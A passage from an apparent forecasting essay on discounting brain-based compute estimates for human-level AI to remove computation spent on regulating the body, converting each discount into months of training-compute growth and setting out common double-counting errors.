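| 95% | Only the extra energy the brain uses during a task goes to thinking | 5 × 10¹³ | 1.3 | 22 months |

The first two assumptions are already generous, although regulatory neurons might each do more computation than average. The evidence for the larger figures is much weaker. The 50 per cent figure combines claims from two rival theories, the 80 per cent figure counts a tiny granule cell the same as a cortical neuron, and the 95 per cent figure misinterprets the small rise in energy use during a task.

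All of these discounts are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates themselves. Carlsmith's main range covers four orders of magnitude, which corresponds to 5.7 years of growth in training computation at the current rate. A 10 per cent discount would shift that range by about 1 per cent of its width, and even the mistaken 95 per cent discount would shift it by only a third. Epoch AI reports that training computation for the top models has grown about 10,000 times since 2020, a factor equal to the whole range.

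### How far to trust the conversion into time

The growth rate is uncertain too. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of growth by a factor of 4 to 6 a year. Across that range, a 10 per cent discount shortens the wait by 21 to 28 days, and an 80 per cent discount shortens it by 11 to 14 months.

Growth may also slow. Part of it comes from longer training runs, which have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects the leading developers to reach that limit around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, total growth would fall from about 5 times a year to about 5 / 1.4, or 3.6 times. A 10 per cent discount would then save 30 days instead of 24. But growth might not slow at all if developers used more chips instead.

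A bigger complication is that F measures the computation needed to run a system, while g measures growth in the computation used for training. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. If the system is run the same number of times during training, cutting the computation per run by 10 per cent cuts training computation by the same proportion, and the table is right. But a smaller system may also need fewer examples. If the number of examples fell in proportion to the system's size, training would take (1 − s)² times as much computation as before, and every saving in the last column would roughly double, so a 10 per cent discount would save about seven weeks.

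Someone with a fixed budget should use the growth rate of AI chip performance per dollar, which Epoch AI estimates at 49 per cent a year since 2023. At that rate, a 10 per cent discount equals about three months of progress and a 50 per cent discount equals 1.7 years. The discounts equal more time on this measure because performance per dollar grows more slowly than developers' spending on training.

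All of these conversions assume that a shortage of computation is holding up human-level AI. If software is the obstacle, a lower estimate doesn't mean human-level AI will arrive sooner. Hardware had already reached the lower brain-based estimates by 2020, so for anyone who accepts those estimates, a discount may only give an earlier date for when hardware became good enough to run such a system.

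### Neurons or mass

The removable share depends on which quantity the estimate is based on. In the table's terms, leaving out the cerebellum saves a year if the estimate is based on the number of neurons (an 80 per cent discount), but only 24 days if it is based on mass (10 per cent).

The cerebellum holds 80 per cent of the brain's neurons but 10 per cent of its mass, while everything outside the cortex and cerebellum holds 0.8 per cent of neurons but 8 per cent of mass. This makes it easy to exaggerate a discount by switching measures. Removing the cerebellum by its share of neurons and the rest of the deep brain by its share of mass would take away 88 per cent of the estimate, cutting it by a factor of about eight. Using neurons for both would take away 80.8 per cent, a factor of about five, and using mass for both would take away only 18 per cent.

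A discount should use a measure that matches the estimate's method, which means mass for Moravec's figure and synapses for Carlsmith's count of spikes. With either measure, leaving out the cerebellum doesn't show how much computation goes to the body's internal state, because the cerebellum's main job isn't to regulate the heart or the gut.

### Ways to subtract too much

One mistake is to subtract the computation that regulates the body twice. An author can exclude it from an estimate by restricting the tasks the machine has to do or by leaving parts of the brain out of the count. Carlsmith restricted the tasks but counted the whole brain, so deducting bodily regulation once is consistent with his definition.

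Other estimates already exclude most of the regulatory tissue. Carlsmith lists a 1997 estimate by Rahul Sarpeshkar, which starts from 2.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the cortex, each receiving about 7.5 spikes a second. Another, from Kurzweil's 2012 book, starts from the computation needed to imitate what Kurzweil calls a "pattern recognizer" in the neocortex and arrives at 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Neither estimate includes the hypothalamus or brainstem, so there is nothing to subtract for them. A separate deduction could be made for bodily regulation within the cortex, but there is much less evidence for it.

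The same mistake can arise with a general allowance for irrelevant processing, such as Byrnes's factor of two. If someone takes that factor to include bodily regulation, halves an estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and then deducts another 50 per cent for the body, they get 2.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s instead of 5 × 10¹⁴. An estimate based on measuring an AI system that already does the task, without scaling up to a whole brain, needs no deduction because the system never regulated a body.

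Deducting cell upkeep from an estimate based on synapses is a different error, because a count of spikes and synapses doesn't include upkeep. About 40 per cent of the brain's energy doesn't go to signalling, and subtracting that share would wrongly cut 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to 6 × 10¹⁴, a reduction equivalent to nearly four months in the table's terms. The deduction makes sense only for an estimate that starts from the brain's power supply, such as Carlsmith's limit method, and even there it isn't a deduction for regulating the body.

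The third error is to subtract every neuron that responds to the body. In Allen's mice, thirst affected the firing of 35 per cent of the recorded neurons. Deleting that share would cut a brain-based estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to 6.5 × 10¹⁴, but it would also delete neurons that recognise smells, choose actions and guide movement. The discount should instead measure how much less work each neuron would have to do if the bodily signal disappeared.

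### Emulations, robots and evolution

A whole-brain emulation is a simulation detailed enough to reproduce how a particular brain works. The case for a discount is weaker here, because the aim is to preserve the brain's organisation as well as its results. The emulated cortex would need signals about breathing, blood pressure and hunger, so the engineer would have to keep the circuits that handle them, or replace them with something that sends plausible signals. The engineer might also have to add computation to simulate a body.

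The level of detail in a brain simulation affects the compute estimate much more than any discount does. According to Carlsmith, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that an emulation could take from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a model of groups of neurons, to 10⁴³, for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules. Most people at a workshop on the subject expected the necessary level of detail to require between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The top of that range assumes that the simulation includes the cells' metabolism, so the usual reason for ignoring cell upkeep doesn't apply there.

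A robot has limbs but no blood pressure or digestion, so an engineer would have to keep some of the circuits for movement but could leave out those for regulation. The robot would have to keep its battery charged and its motors from overheating, but those tasks involve far fewer variables than regulating a human body, and finding a charging point uses the same vision and planning as any other errand. The discount for regulation would therefore be nearly the same for a robot as for a program that only writes code, while the discount for movement would mostly disappear.

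It is harder to choose a discount for estimates of the computation done by evolution. Some forecasters ask how much computation it would take to repeat the process that produced human intelligence. The simplest calculation multiplies the number of animals alive at a time by the FLOP/s of a typical nervous system and the number of seconds over which animals have been evolving. Most of those animals were very small, so the human brain is a poor guide to the share of their computation that served the body. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, nearly 7 per cent of neurons belong to the feeding pump alone. Removing 7 per cent would lower the total by only 0.03 orders of magnitude, but that figure excludes the rest of the worm's bodily regulation.

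The number of generations evolution took could justify a larger discount than any calculation based on neurons. For much of that time, natural selection was improving lungs, guts and immune systems, which an engineer who wanted only intelligence wouldn't need to evolve again. But selection can improve a gut and a brain in the same generations, so ignoring the gut might not make the search much shorter. Survival also determined which brains left descendants. An engineer who removed the body would need another test of which brains were better, and running that test could take more computation than regulating the body did.
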